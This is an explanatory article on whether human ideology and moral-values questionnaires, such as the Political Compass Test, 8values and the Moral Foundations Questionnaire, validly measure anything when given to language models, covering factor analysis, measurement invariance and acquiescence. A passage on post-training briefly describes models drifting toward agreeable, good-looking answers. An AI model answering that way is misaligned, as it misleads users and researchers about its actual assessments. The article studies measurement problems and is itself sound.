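# Construct validity of human ideology scales applied to language models

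## What a scale measures and how its validity is tested

An ideology scale is a questionnaire that places a person on one or more political dimensions, usually by asking how far they agree with certain statements. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and report the scores as the models' political leanings or moral values. Whether a score means the same for a model as for a person is a question of construct validity. In psychological testing, where the term comes from, construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute the scale is named after.

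Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire of 62 statements with an economic left-right axis and a social libertarian-authoritarian axis. She pastes in each statement, enters the replies on the website, gets a point in the lower left of the chart, and reports that the model is "left-libertarian". If the respondent were a person, readers would infer from that label that he would answer much the same way next week, that his views on taxes and welfare are consistent with each other, that he votes and argues accordingly, and that his political outlook produced his answers. With a model, each of these inferences needs its own check, because any of them could be false even if the point on the chart is the same.

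### Items, constructs and the one-factor model

Each statement or question on a scale is an item. A researcher can see the answers to items but not the economic conservatism behind them. Psychologists call a hidden attribute of this kind a latent construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which explained the then-new idea of construct validity, defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people" that shows up in test performance, and limiting the definition to people needed no justification at the time.

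Most scales assume a simple account of how the construct gets into the answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving AI systems human tests, state it as one equation, in which an answer equals an intercept, plus a loading times the construct, plus error:

Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ ξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to item i and ξ is the respondent's position on the construct. If zero is the average position, the intercept τᵢ is the answer an average respondent gives. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer changes with ξ. The error εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word or an opinion about that one topic only.

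Researchers don't observe ξ directly, but they can test the equation by checking how the items correlate. If the errors of two items are unrelated, the items correlate only because both depend on ξ, and on standardised scores their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. In exploratory factor analysis the data determine how many factors there are and which items load on which. In confirmatory factor analysis the researcher fixes the pattern beforehand (say, economic items on one factor and social items on another) and checks how closely the correlations it implies match the observed ones. Two indices usually report the match:

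- The comparative fit index (CFI) starts from a baseline model in which no items correlate at all, and reports how much of that model's misfit the proposed model removes. The best value is 1.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) reports the misfit that remains per degree of freedom, so that a model gains less from simply having more free parameters. The best value is 0.

These tests need many respondents who differ from one another. Correlations between items can't be calculated from a single set of answers, so researchers studying language models have to decide what counts as a respondent before they can run a factor analysis.

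Reliability is the consistency of a score. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three ways to check it: giving the same scale twice (test-retest), giving a reworded version with the same meaning (parallel forms), and testing whether the items on one scale agree with each other (internal consistency). The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between items and the number of items. At an average correlation of 0.3, four items give an alpha of 0.63 and twenty items give 0.90, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated.

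Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, describe high reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, a respondent who ticks "agree" on every line is perfectly consistent over repetitions and rewordings, but the score does not measure their politics. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can even lower validity. Correlations between items support a scale's validity only if the theory of the construct calls for them.

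### Two accounts of validity

An attribute like anxiety has no gold standard to check a test against, since a psychiatrist's rating may be as fallible as the questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl therefore defined a construct by its expected relations to things anyone can observe and to other constructs. They called this set of relations a nomological network. A test is valid to the degree that its scores behave as the network predicts.

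"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an invented example of a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition would have predicted a different pattern, so the test is provisionally interpreted as a measure of anxiety. The paper also describes a real case that is closer to politics. Thurstone and Chave validated their scale of attitudes toward the church by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. The scale's validity would have been in serious doubt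 if the groups had scored alike, but perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because attendance and attitude are different things.

Two features of this account matter for language models. The first is that validity comes in degrees. If a test of creativity correlates at .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. The second is that people who disagree about the network will disagree about the evidence. If one researcher takes "ideology" to mean a stable pattern of stated opinions, and another takes it to mean a disposition that also shapes what a model writes when nobody asks about politics, the same finding can validate a scale for only one of them.

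Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other measures are not part of this definition. On this view, researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the answers.

For human respondents, the two accounts often lead to similar work. Cronbach and Meehl also asked which constructs account for the variance in a test, which is nearly a causal question. For language models, the accounts can lead to different conclusions. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing could have learned which opinions go together, so its answers could correlate as human answers do even if no political outlook produced them. On the network account, those correlations would be weak evidence for the scale until somebody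 tests predictions about behaviour, but on the causal account they would not settle whether the scale is valid. Lin is close to the causal account in arguing that good psychometric statistics do not establish what, if anything, the score refers to in the model. In his example, a model can endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that a language model has either. Ideology is a less clear case, since it is not obvious that holding an economic position requires a body.

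The causal account is difficult to apply because it is hard to show that an attribute exists, even in people. Researchers usually look for one by studying how people differ, but Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a measurement model for differences between people does not describe what happens inside any one of them. A single left-right factor in a sample of voters describes how those voters differ. Saying that each voter has a left-right position that causes her answers requires a further inference, and a claim about one chatbot requires the same inference.

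### The kinds of evidence

The reference work on validation is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). NCME calls it the gold standard of guidance on testing on its *Testing Standards* page. Sireci and Padilla (2014) recount in *Validating assessments* that the first full edition, in 1954, listed separate types of validity, and that the *Standards* did not replace these types with sources of evidence for a single judgement until 1999. The 2014 edition kept that scheme and attaches validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, so the phrase "a valid test" is, strictly speaking, incomplete without naming both. Lin concludes that giving a scale to a model instead of a person changes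 what the score could mean, and that the scale's record with people does not transfer by itself.

Four of the sources bear directly on ideology scales.

- **Content.** Do the items cover the domain? A scale of economic ideology that asks only about taxes leaves out most of it. For models Lin adds a threat that human testing rarely faces. The items may stand word for word in the training data, and the model may then respond to a familiar questionnaire and not to the question.
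- **Response processes.** Do respondents arrive at their answers in the way that the interpretation assumes? A voter is supposed to consult her opinion. If a model instead completes the sentence with words that often occur together, the answer has a different origin, even where the words are identical.
- **Internal structure.** Do the items correlate in the pattern that the theory predicts? This is where factor analysis comes in. An inventory built for five traits that yields three or seven factors in a new population has failed this check.
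- **Relations to other variables.** Scores should correlate highly with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and weakly with measures of different ones (discriminant validity). They should also agree with behaviour on realistic tasks, which is ecological validity.

The fifth source, the consequences of testing, concerns what happens when people act on the scores.

Strong evidence of one kind does not make up for missing evidence of another. Most of the dispute over models concerns response processes and behaviour. Evidence about response processes is among the hardest to collect even with people, who can think aloud for an interviewer. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers ever carried out the validation programme that Cronbach and Meehl laid out, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown even in people.

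### Comparing groups: measurement invariance

Calling a model "left-libertarian" places it relative to a centre and usually, by implication, relative to the scale's intended respondents. This comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the construct in the same way in both groups. In the formal definition that Sühr and colleagues take from Meredith, two respondents with the same position on the construct have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

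Researchers test for invariance in steps, each requiring one more part of the equation to be equal across groups. *Evaluating Individual Students' Perceptions of Instructional Quality*, which compared ratings of teaching across countries, describes the steps and the comparison each one permits.

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Number of factors, and which items load on which | No scores yet |
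| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages on the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Averages of raw scores |

At each step the researcher checks whether the fit gets noticeably worse. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, accepts a step if the CFI falls by no more than .010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than .015, but notes that there is no consensus on such limits. Failure at the configural step is the most serious because, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, it means that the groups differ in the construct itself or in the items that measure it, so their scores can't be meaningfully compared.

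An invented example shows the effect of a failure at the scalar step. Two groups answer ten items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and agreement always counts as economically right-wing. The loadings are equal across the groups, and both groups have the same average position on the construct. In group A, every item has an intercept of 3.0. Members of group B tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, and this raises every intercept by 0.8. Group A therefore averages 3.0 and group B 3.8, so a reader would place B well to the right of A even though their average ideology is the same.

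If all members of group B share the same shift of 0.8, alpha and the correlations between items do not change, and a one-factor model fits as well as it did in A. The error appears only when someone compares intercepts across groups. Such a shift is plausible. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey items on family and gender roles, cites evidence that respondents in Spain, Italy and Greece acquiesce more than those in Germany, France and England.

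### What reverse-keyed items repair, and what they distort

The standard remedy is to word half the items in the opposite direction. If five of the ten items are reworded to express left-wing positions, the researcher reverses their scores, so an answer of 3.8 counts as 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. Group B then averages 3.8 on the right-wing items and 2.2 on the reversed ones. Its overall average is 3.0, the same as group A's, so the false difference disappears.

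Balancing a scale between left-wing and right-wing items removes acquiescence only from the average score. People differ in how readily they agree, and this shifts all of a person's raw answers in the same direction. Suppose right-wing items have a standardised loading of 0.7 and left-wing items a loading of −0.7. Without acquiescence, two items worded in the same direction correlate at 0.49 and two worded in opposite directions at −0.49. If the tendency to agree varies across respondents and adds a quarter of each item's original variance, the correlations become 0.59 and −0.19. Factor analysis will then group the right-wing items and the left-wing items into two loosely related clusters, and an unwary analyst will report two dimensions where the items measure one.

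Petrowski, Duhm and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, show how large the effect of acquiescence can be in people. They gave 2,522 German adults a four-item scale of how far people feel in control of their lives, which mixed items such as "If I work hard, I will succeed" with items about fate and other people. Their criteria for good fit were a CFI above .95 and an RMSEA below .08 or .10. A one-factor model failed both, at .834 and .291. Adding a second factor that raised or lowered all of a person's answers together brought the values to .995 and .070, but a model with two separate content factors fitted equally well, at .995 and .069. Because fit alone could not decide between the two models, they preferred the acquiescence reading as the simpler one and the one they had expected. The size of the effect is specific to this short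 scale, but the same mechanism applies to any agree-disagree scale with items worded in both directions, including ideology scales.

Even in the average, acquiescence cancels out only if regular and reversed items attract equal amounts of it. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on short personality scales, points out that this is unlikely when the reversed items often contain a "not".

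Balanced scales can also give misleading scores for language models. Sühr and colleagues note that a respondent who picks the same option for every item gets a middling score when half the items are reverse-scored, and that earlier work found this pattern in models trained to follow instructions. Human averages on the personality inventory they discuss lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, so such a respondent's score looks like an ordinary person's. Lin cites the same line of work for models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". These findings concern personality items and do not show that models acquiesce on political ones, but a model that agreed with every item on a balanced left-right scale would likewise score as a centrist.

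### How a language model answers an item

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To administer an item, a researcher writes a prompt with the instructions, the statement and the answer options. The model might assign 5 per cent to "strongly disagree", 40 per cent to "disagree", 45 per cent to "agree" and 10 per cent to "strongly agree". The software then draws one option at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely option.

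A model's response to one item can therefore be scored in several ways. On a scale from 1 to 4, the most likely option here is 3, the probability-weighted average is 2.6, and a single sampled answer will fall on the disagreeing side 45 per cent of the time. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero will get 3 on almost every repetition. In a person, that consistency would be high test-retest reliability, but here it results from the temperature setting and hides how evenly the probabilities are split.

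Jung and colleagues tested scales of sexism and racism and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on 13 models, using methods fairly typical of current practice. They kept the original instructions and answer options, but presented each item separately so that earlier items could not influence later ones. They added strict directions about the format because models often refuse sensitive questions. They ran everything five times with different random seeds, at each model's default temperature. They read the chosen option from the text the model wrote rather than from the probabilities of the first token, because earlier studies had found written answers more reliable.

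Almost all the models in such studies have also gone through post-training. Training on text prediction alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a questionnaire item with another questionnaire item. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. One threat Lin lists is that post-training can also make a model agreeable, or draw it toward answers that look good, a tendency called social desirability in human testing. If a model endorses nearly every attractive item at close to the maximum, its answers vary little, the items correlate for reasons unrelated to their content, and alpha is artificially high. The answer that looks good is usually obvious on personality items. On a statement about taxes or immigration, it depends on who is judging, and for a post-trained model the judges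 include whoever decided which answers the training should reward.

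## The ideology scales and their record with human respondents

A language model can get an odd score because of something about the model or because the scale doesn't work well even with people. Telling these apart requires knowing how the scale performs with human respondents. Researchers have borrowed three families of scales for language models: political quizzes from the web, left-right scales from survey research, and questionnaires about moral values. The last two families have data from large human samples, but there is little published evidence on how the web quizzes, which include the Political Compass Test, perform with people.

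### The Political Compass: propositions and hidden weights

The political journalist Wayne Brittenden launched the Political Compass website at the end of 2000. It uses two axes, on the theory that the usual left-right line mixes opinions about the economy with opinions about personal freedom. The psychologist Hans Eysenck had already proposed two axes in 1954, based on survey data, and the American libertarian activist David Nolan drew a chart of economic and personal freedom in 1969.

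Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, count the 62 propositions by topic: 7 on country and world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". There is no midpoint, so people with no opinion have to pick a side. Some propositions are also hard to oppose, such as the one that economic globalisation, if inevitable, should serve humanity before transnational corporations. A free-trader who thinks globalisation makes everyone richer could agree with that as readily as a socialist.

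The site does not publish the rule that turns answers into coordinates. Its FAQ, as quoted in the encyclopaedia article *The Political Compass*, cites "a strict policy against releasing this information". But anyone can submit answers and see the resulting coordinates, so researchers can work out the rule. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) submitted 372 complete sets of random answers, recorded the two coordinates for each, and fitted a linear model in which every answer adds a fixed number of points to a coordinate. They fitted the model on 322 sets and tested it on the other 50, where the typical error was about 0.003 points on axes that run from −10 to +10. The site's rule is therefore almost certainly a weighted sum.

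| | Economic axis | Social axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propositions that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average points between a proposition's two extreme answers | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| Lowest and highest value for a single proposition | 0.75 and 1.38 | 0.36 and 0.57 |
| Standard deviation of the coordinate under random answers | about 2.0 | about 1.2 |

One proposition, that a free market requires restrictions on predatory multinationals, counts towards neither axis. Debevc and colleagues checked this by hand on the website, and the coordinates stayed the same whichever answer they chose. An earlier reconstruction, which Gurgurov and colleagues used, has 17 economic and 45 social propositions. The two versions differ on only one proposition besides the unweighted one.

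The weights differ because the two axes are both 20 points long but have different numbers of propositions. The economic axis has 18 propositions weighted at 1.11 each, and the other axis has 43 weighted at 0.47 each, so both totals come to about 20. Each economic proposition therefore moves the coordinate more than twice as far as a proposition on the other axis.

Suppose two voters give identical answers except on three economic and three social propositions, where one takes the left-wing or libertarian extreme and the other takes the opposite extreme. If these propositions have average weights, the voters end up 3.3 points apart on the economic axis and 1.4 points apart on the social axis. On the chart they appear to disagree mainly about economics, although they disagree on three propositions of each kind. They would have to take opposite extremes on seven social propositions to be 3.3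 points apart on the social axis.

The heavier weights also make the economic coordinate noisier. Respondents who answer at random land at the centre on average, but if their coordinates are roughly normally distributed, about 31 per cent of them will land more than two points away on the economic axis, against about 11 per cent on the social axis. A single economic score of −2 is therefore weak evidence of a left-wing outlook, unless there is separate evidence that the respondent was responding to the content of the questions.

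Agreeing with everything has a different effect from answering at random. Debevc and colleagues point out that a respondent who always agrees can move towards an edge of the chart, because the political effects of agreeing do not cancel out across the test's propositions. Acquiescence can therefore look like ideology on this test, even in the average score.

### Where the centre is, and who has validated the test

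Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that the centre of the chart (0, 0) represents the average member of any public. To their knowledge, the site has not substantially revised the propositions or weights since 2001, so some items may concern disputes that have faded, while newer disputes are missing. They recommend reading the coordinates as relative positions within a fixed historical framework.

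For its 12-question quiz on party politics, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, chose questions that were consistently associated with party identification in its 2012 survey of political values. It weighted each question by the strength of that correlation and set the centre at the average registered voter. Pew published these choices, so readers can challenge them. Unlike the centre of the Political Compass, the centre of Pew's quiz is based on a known group of people at a known date.

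Peer-reviewed studies of the Political Compass Test's reliability, factor structure or relation to voting are hard to find. The test's website has a page of "professional feedback" with dozens of testimonials, mostly from teachers and academics, but no reliability figures. Several contributors say their result seemed accurate. That is some evidence, but people who disliked their result had less reason to write in, and the site chose which testimonials to print. One contributor suggests that the site discuss its scoring method.

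*Perceived vs. Actual Political Orientation* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closer to a test. It compares how 196 university students in Bangladesh assessed their own orientation with their results on the Political Compass Test. But the study treats the test result as the students' "actual" orientation and measures the accuracy of their self-assessments against it. A mismatch could also mean that the test placed the students wrongly, and the study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

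For comparison, Demel (2023), in *Beyond bidimensional measures*, describes a standard validation of a new German scale of political orientation, with an exploratory factor analysis of 1,089 people followed by a confirmatory analysis of 303 others. Demel then tested whether scores were more strongly related to self-identification, an older conservatism questionnaire and voting intention than to religiosity and empathy. The scale passed these tests, and Demel also concluded that the same two dimensions may not underlie political orientation in every culture. Without similar validation, the two axes of the Political Compass Test remain a plausible proposal about how opinions group together.

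### 8values and its relatives

8values and SapplyValues are web quizzes in the same style. 8values reports positions on four axes, and SapplyValues reports three: economic left-right, libertarian-authoritarian, and progressive-conservative. In *Designing the Ideal Political Identity Questionnaire Using Machine Learning and Ideology Scales*, Nikolić, Sergaš and Tkalčič gave 60 people, mostly Serbian students, 37 items from the 8values government axis, on which a high score is libertarian. They compared the results with where respondents placed themselves on a seven-point line from libertarian to authoritarian, and with the Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale, an academic questionnaire about submission to authority, adherence to norms and perceived threat.

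The 8values score correlated at −0.72 with authoritarian self-placement and at −0.87 with the academic scale. This is good convergent evidence, and better than any comparable evidence for the Political Compass. But the sample was small, with only 60 respondents, none of whom chose "strongly authoritarian". The 95 per cent interval for the −0.72 correlation runs from roughly −0.82 to −0.57. The study provides no evidence about the other 8values axes or SapplyValues.

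Nikolić and colleagues then built a shorter questionnaire. They selected the items from four instruments that best predicted self-placement and fitted a two-factor model to 43 of them. Internal consistency was excellent (alphas of .91 and .92), but the model fitted poorly (CFI = .707, RMSEA = .115), probably partly because 60 people are very few for 43 items. These figures describe the mixed set of items, so they are not evidence for or against the validity of 8values itself.

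Voting advice applications, websites that match a voter's answers with the positions of parties, use similar agree-disagree items and often plot the user on a political map. Bruinsma found in a thesis on these applications that users do not always understand the questions or use the answer categories as intended, which makes the scales used to draw the map problematic. Changing an item from positive to negative wording altered both the answers and how well a user matched each party. These respondents were voters with real opinions, so some sensitivity to wording would not by itself distinguish a language model from people.

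### Self-placement and issue batteries

Survey researchers mainly measure ideology by asking people to place themselves on a line from left to right, or by asking about a set of issues and combining the answers. Self-placement takes one question, but the result depends on what the respondent thinks "left" means. It also hides combinations of left and right views. When a reader raised the concern that people with strong but diverging opinions average them and call themselves "moderate", Pew Research Center conceded that its standard question assumes a single dimension and that this does not work for everyone. In 2006, Pew placed its respondents on separate economic and social dimensions and found that the single line failed to describe many of them.

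Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, compared the two methods with far more data. They combined 1,299 items from nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies, covering 1.14 million people. Items that appear in more than one survey made it possible to place people who answered different questionnaires on the same scale. They estimated each person's position on up to four dimensions: social liberalism, economic left-right, commitment to democracy, and anti-elite sentiment. They excluded left-right self-placement from the estimates to use it as an independent check.

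Within countries, self-placement correlated at only 0.17 with social positions and 0.13 with economic ones. The correlation was much higher in the United States (0.51) and France (0.50), but negative in Slovakia (−0.20) and Czechia (−0.18). The study attributes the negative correlations to the association of the word "left" with the former communist regimes. So a person or model that calls itself left-wing may hold quite different opinions depending on which country's usage it follows.

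### Constraint, and whether economic and social views go together

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for the degree to which one of a person's opinions predicts the others. If constraint is high, a researcher who knows someone's view of taxes can make a fair guess at their view of abortion, and a single left-right score summarises both. If it is low, the same score averages unrelated opinions, so a one-dimensional ideology scale needs constraint to work.

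In most countries, economically conservative respondents are not noticeably more likely to be socially conservative. Ibrahim and colleagues found a median within-country correlation of −0.015 between economic and social conservatism, and the correlation exceeded 0.1 in only 19 of the 83 countries where they could test it. In the United States it was 0.70, so a researcher who looked only at Americans would conclude that the two are nearly the same thing.

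Political interest also matters, but only in some countries. In 11 countries where opinions cohered and the surveys asked about political interest, the correlation between the dimensions rose from 0.12 in the least interested third of respondents to 0.36 in the most interested third. Elsewhere the dimensions were unrelated at every level of interest. Converse's claim that constraint is found mainly among attentive people therefore holds in the countries where opinions cohere.

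The median correlation is close to zero, but some of the low correlations probably understate the real connection, because measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. The economic dimension is the weakest part of the data. In many countries it is measured by a single question about redistribution, and the reliability of the pooled scale is 0.69. However, this kind of error would not turn a positive correlation negative, and the correlation was positive in fewer than half of the countries.

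Measurement invariance is the more serious worry. The study fitted each dimension separately in five regions and compared how strongly each item tracked the dimension. These values, which serve the same purpose as loadings, had median correlations across regions of 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment, 0.57 for economic left-right and only 0.28 for social liberalism. An item that separates liberals from conservatives in one region may hardly do so in another. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat their country results on social liberalism as a ranking and not as measurements. The difference between the United States and the median country is large enough to remain despite considerable variation in how the items work, but small differences between countries are not.

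Left-right scales also do not cover democracy or elites, yet one of these was the most divisive dimension in 39 of the 81 countries with data on all four. Iraq, for example, is at the 79th percentile worldwide for division over democracy and the 93rd for division over elites. A left-right questionnaire would miss this and make the country look broadly in agreement, because Iraq is only at the 14th percentile for division on social issues and the 15th on economic ones.

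The two axes of the Political Compass look sensible, since economic and social views separate in most of the world, but among Americans the two are strongly linked. A strong link between a language model's economic and social answers would therefore resemble the American pattern, and a weak link would resemble that of the median country. Neither result alone could show whether the model has an ideology. A human average is also a loose standard. After correcting for error, Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 76 per cent of the variation in social positions and 88 per cent in economic positions to differences between people in the same country.

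### Moral foundations: the theory and the questionnaire

Moral foundations theory began as an account of moral judgement, and political psychologists adopted it later. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that people judge right and wrong through several quick intuitions that are partly innate and then shaped by culture. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the ancestral problem each foundation is supposed to have solved. Care protected children, fairness made two-way partnerships beneficial, loyalty held coalitions together, authority managed relationships within hierarchies, and purity (or sanctity) kept people away from disease. Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations, and the other three are called the binding foundations.

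The standard questionnaire, the MFQ-30, has six items for each foundation. On three of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. On the other three, they rate how much they agree or disagree with a statement. All use a six-point scale. A foundation's score is the sum of its six items, from 6 to 36.

None of this mentions parties or policies, so the link to ideology is empirical. Liberals tend to rate care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives rate all five more evenly. As expected, the binding score minus the individualizing score correlated at 0.73 with conservative self-placement among Nikolić and colleagues' 60 respondents. Subtracting one score from the other also removes most of the effect of a tendency to rate everything high, much as reversed items cancel acquiescence. If a study reports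 only a high purity score, for a person or a model, the score could reflect that tendency.

### Five foundations or two clusters

The theory predicts that the 30 items will form five factors. Zangari and colleagues report that Graham and colleagues (2011) found this structure across diverse cultures. In Sweden, Nilsson and Erlandsson (2015) compared the five-factor model with two- and three-factor models. The five-factor model fitted best, but its fit was still not satisfactory, so it may misdescribe how the items correlate.

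*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports statistics for 1,282 members of a web panel who answered a Norwegian version of the MFQ-30 in 2021. Average scores were 26.7 for care and 27.0 for fairness, compared with 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity. Cronbach's alpha was modest, ranging from .62 for care to .72 for purity. For a six-item scale, an alpha of .62 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.21.

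Low reliability also makes the foundations look less closely related than they are. The classical correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For care and fairness, this gives 0.61 / √(0.62 × 0.64) = 0.97. The table shows the observed correlations, with the corrected values in brackets.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
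| Fairness | 0.61 (0.97) | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.37 (0.56) | 0.30 (0.45) | | |
| Authority | 0.18 (0.28) | 0.08 (0.12) | 0.67 (0.96) | |
| Purity | 0.32 (0.48) | 0.22 (0.32) | 0.64 (0.90) | 0.65 (0.93) |

The two clusters are clear even without the correction. Correlations are 0.61 within the individualizing pair, 0.64 to 0.67 among the binding foundations, and 0.08 to 0.37 between the clusters. After correction, care and fairness are almost indistinguishable, and so are loyalty and authority. The corrected figures are probably somewhat too high, because alpha often underestimates reliability when items are varied, and because all five foundations share the same two question formats, which adds correlation unrelated to morality. But the questionnaire clearly separates neighbouring foundations poorly, which is a failure of discriminant validity in people.

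This is compatible with the Swedish result. A five-factor model allows its factors to correlate to any degree, so it can fit slightly better than a two-factor model even when the five factors reduce to two for most practical purposes. The two clusters are enough for the political use of the questionnaire. Claiming that a respondent values loyalty more than authority requires all five factors, and the evidence from human respondents for separating them that finely is weak.

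A language model whose answers separated into the five moral foundations would fit the theory better than the Norwegian respondents' answers do, while one whose answers formed two overlapping clusters would match the Norwegian data. Researchers who ask whether a model has "the human structure" therefore first have to decide whether to compare it with the theory or with the human data.

Even a carefully screened human sample contains some poor answers. After 35 inattentive respondents had been removed from the Norwegian data, Andersen and Dichas applied a stricter rule to two control items, one that attentive people should rate low and one they should rate high. About 8 per cent of the remaining respondents failed. Only 33 per cent chose the extreme answer on both items, so a language model that always did so would answer them more consistently than the people it was compared with.

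### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues published a revision, the MFQ-2, in 2023. It has 36 items and six foundations (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Made-in China, Thinking in America*). The revision replaces fairness with equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match merit or contribution. The distinction matters for politics because a socialist and a free-marketeer can both care a great deal about fairness and mean opposite things by it. All items use the same answer format, in which respondents rate how well a statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well").

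Haslett and colleagues reused the answers of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. They standardised each person's ratings, so that a general habit of rating high or low could not affect the comparison, and then measured how similar each person's pattern of ratings was to the average pattern in each country. The Chinese average resembled Chinese individuals more than American ones on 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey, as expected, but on the MFQ-2 it resembled American individuals slightly more.

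Haslett and colleagues take this as a sign of how much values vary within a society. If Chinese participants differ more from one another, their average will match many of them poorly. The items could also relate to the foundations differently in the two countries. The similarity scores cannot rule that out, since they compare patterns of answers without testing loadings or intercepts. Both explanations complicate studies that match a language model to a national average on the MFQ-2, because the same measure would also rate the average Chinese respondent as slightly more American than Chinese.

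## Whether a language model can be the subject of an ideology scale

A scale that works well for people could still produce meaningless scores for a language model, because a model may be the wrong kind of respondent. Some critics doubt that the concept of ideology applies to a model at all, while others only want more evidence before anyone interprets a score. Defenders of the scales also disagree among themselves, mainly about whether "ideology" refers to a cause of a model's answers or just to a summary of them.

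### A test calibrated to people

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a language model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without first checking that the test's measurement model also holds for language models. They compare giving a language model such a test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

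A language model's score on a human scale could lose its meaning because the scale's loadings and intercepts come from a particular group of people. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality inventory calibrated on English-speaking adults. Its loadings may not hold for other respondents. Even if the loadings matched, the construct might not apply to language models. Psychologists identified these traits by observing people, who have bodies and live among others, and language models may differ from one another in other ways than people do.

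Sühr and colleagues also criticise how researchers usually test the claim. They follow the psychologist Paul Meehl in holding that a good theory should face "grave danger" of refutation, and a study that only reports a model's score creates no such danger. Readers can take a score near the human average as a sign that the model is human-like, and a distant score as a sign that it has a different personality. The Political Compass has the same weakness, since every point on its chart represents a possible ideology.

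However, psychologists often use existing tests on new populations. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of several hundred studies, compare the problem to one in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers give a questionnaire from one culture to people in another without checking that the concepts match. The remedy there is to test for equivalence. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a language model lacks personality, and accept that researchers can only run the same kind of test, checking whether the measurement model explains a language model's answers as well as it explains people's.

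The calibration argument therefore requires anyone who interprets a model's score to justify that interpretation, but it doesn't rule out doing so. Some comparisons between people also lack this justification, as with the items on social liberalism that worked so differently across world regions. The argument applies most directly to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the survey scales, which are supported by human data. The Political Compass Test has no published calibration, so its scores need to be justified from scratch for both people and models.

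### One individual, a population or a character

Researchers also disagree about whether a model counts as one respondent or many. Many studies treat it as an individual with one score, which is close to how users think of a chatbot. Others treat it as a population, because it assigns a probability to every answer and learned those probabilities from the writing of many people. On this view, a researcher can sample a thousand answers from the model and compare their distribution with that of a survey of a thousand voters.

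Lin argues that neither treatment fits. A thousand answers from one model share the same parameters and training, so they are not independent the way answers from a thousand voters are. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.016. That describes how precisely the researcher knows this model's average under this prompt, and it is not a margin of error for any wider group. Lin also cites a study in which simulated participants reproduced classic results on bargaining and obedience. They did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds, where averaging many people's guesses cancels out their separate mistakes, because the simulated participants did not make separate mistakes.

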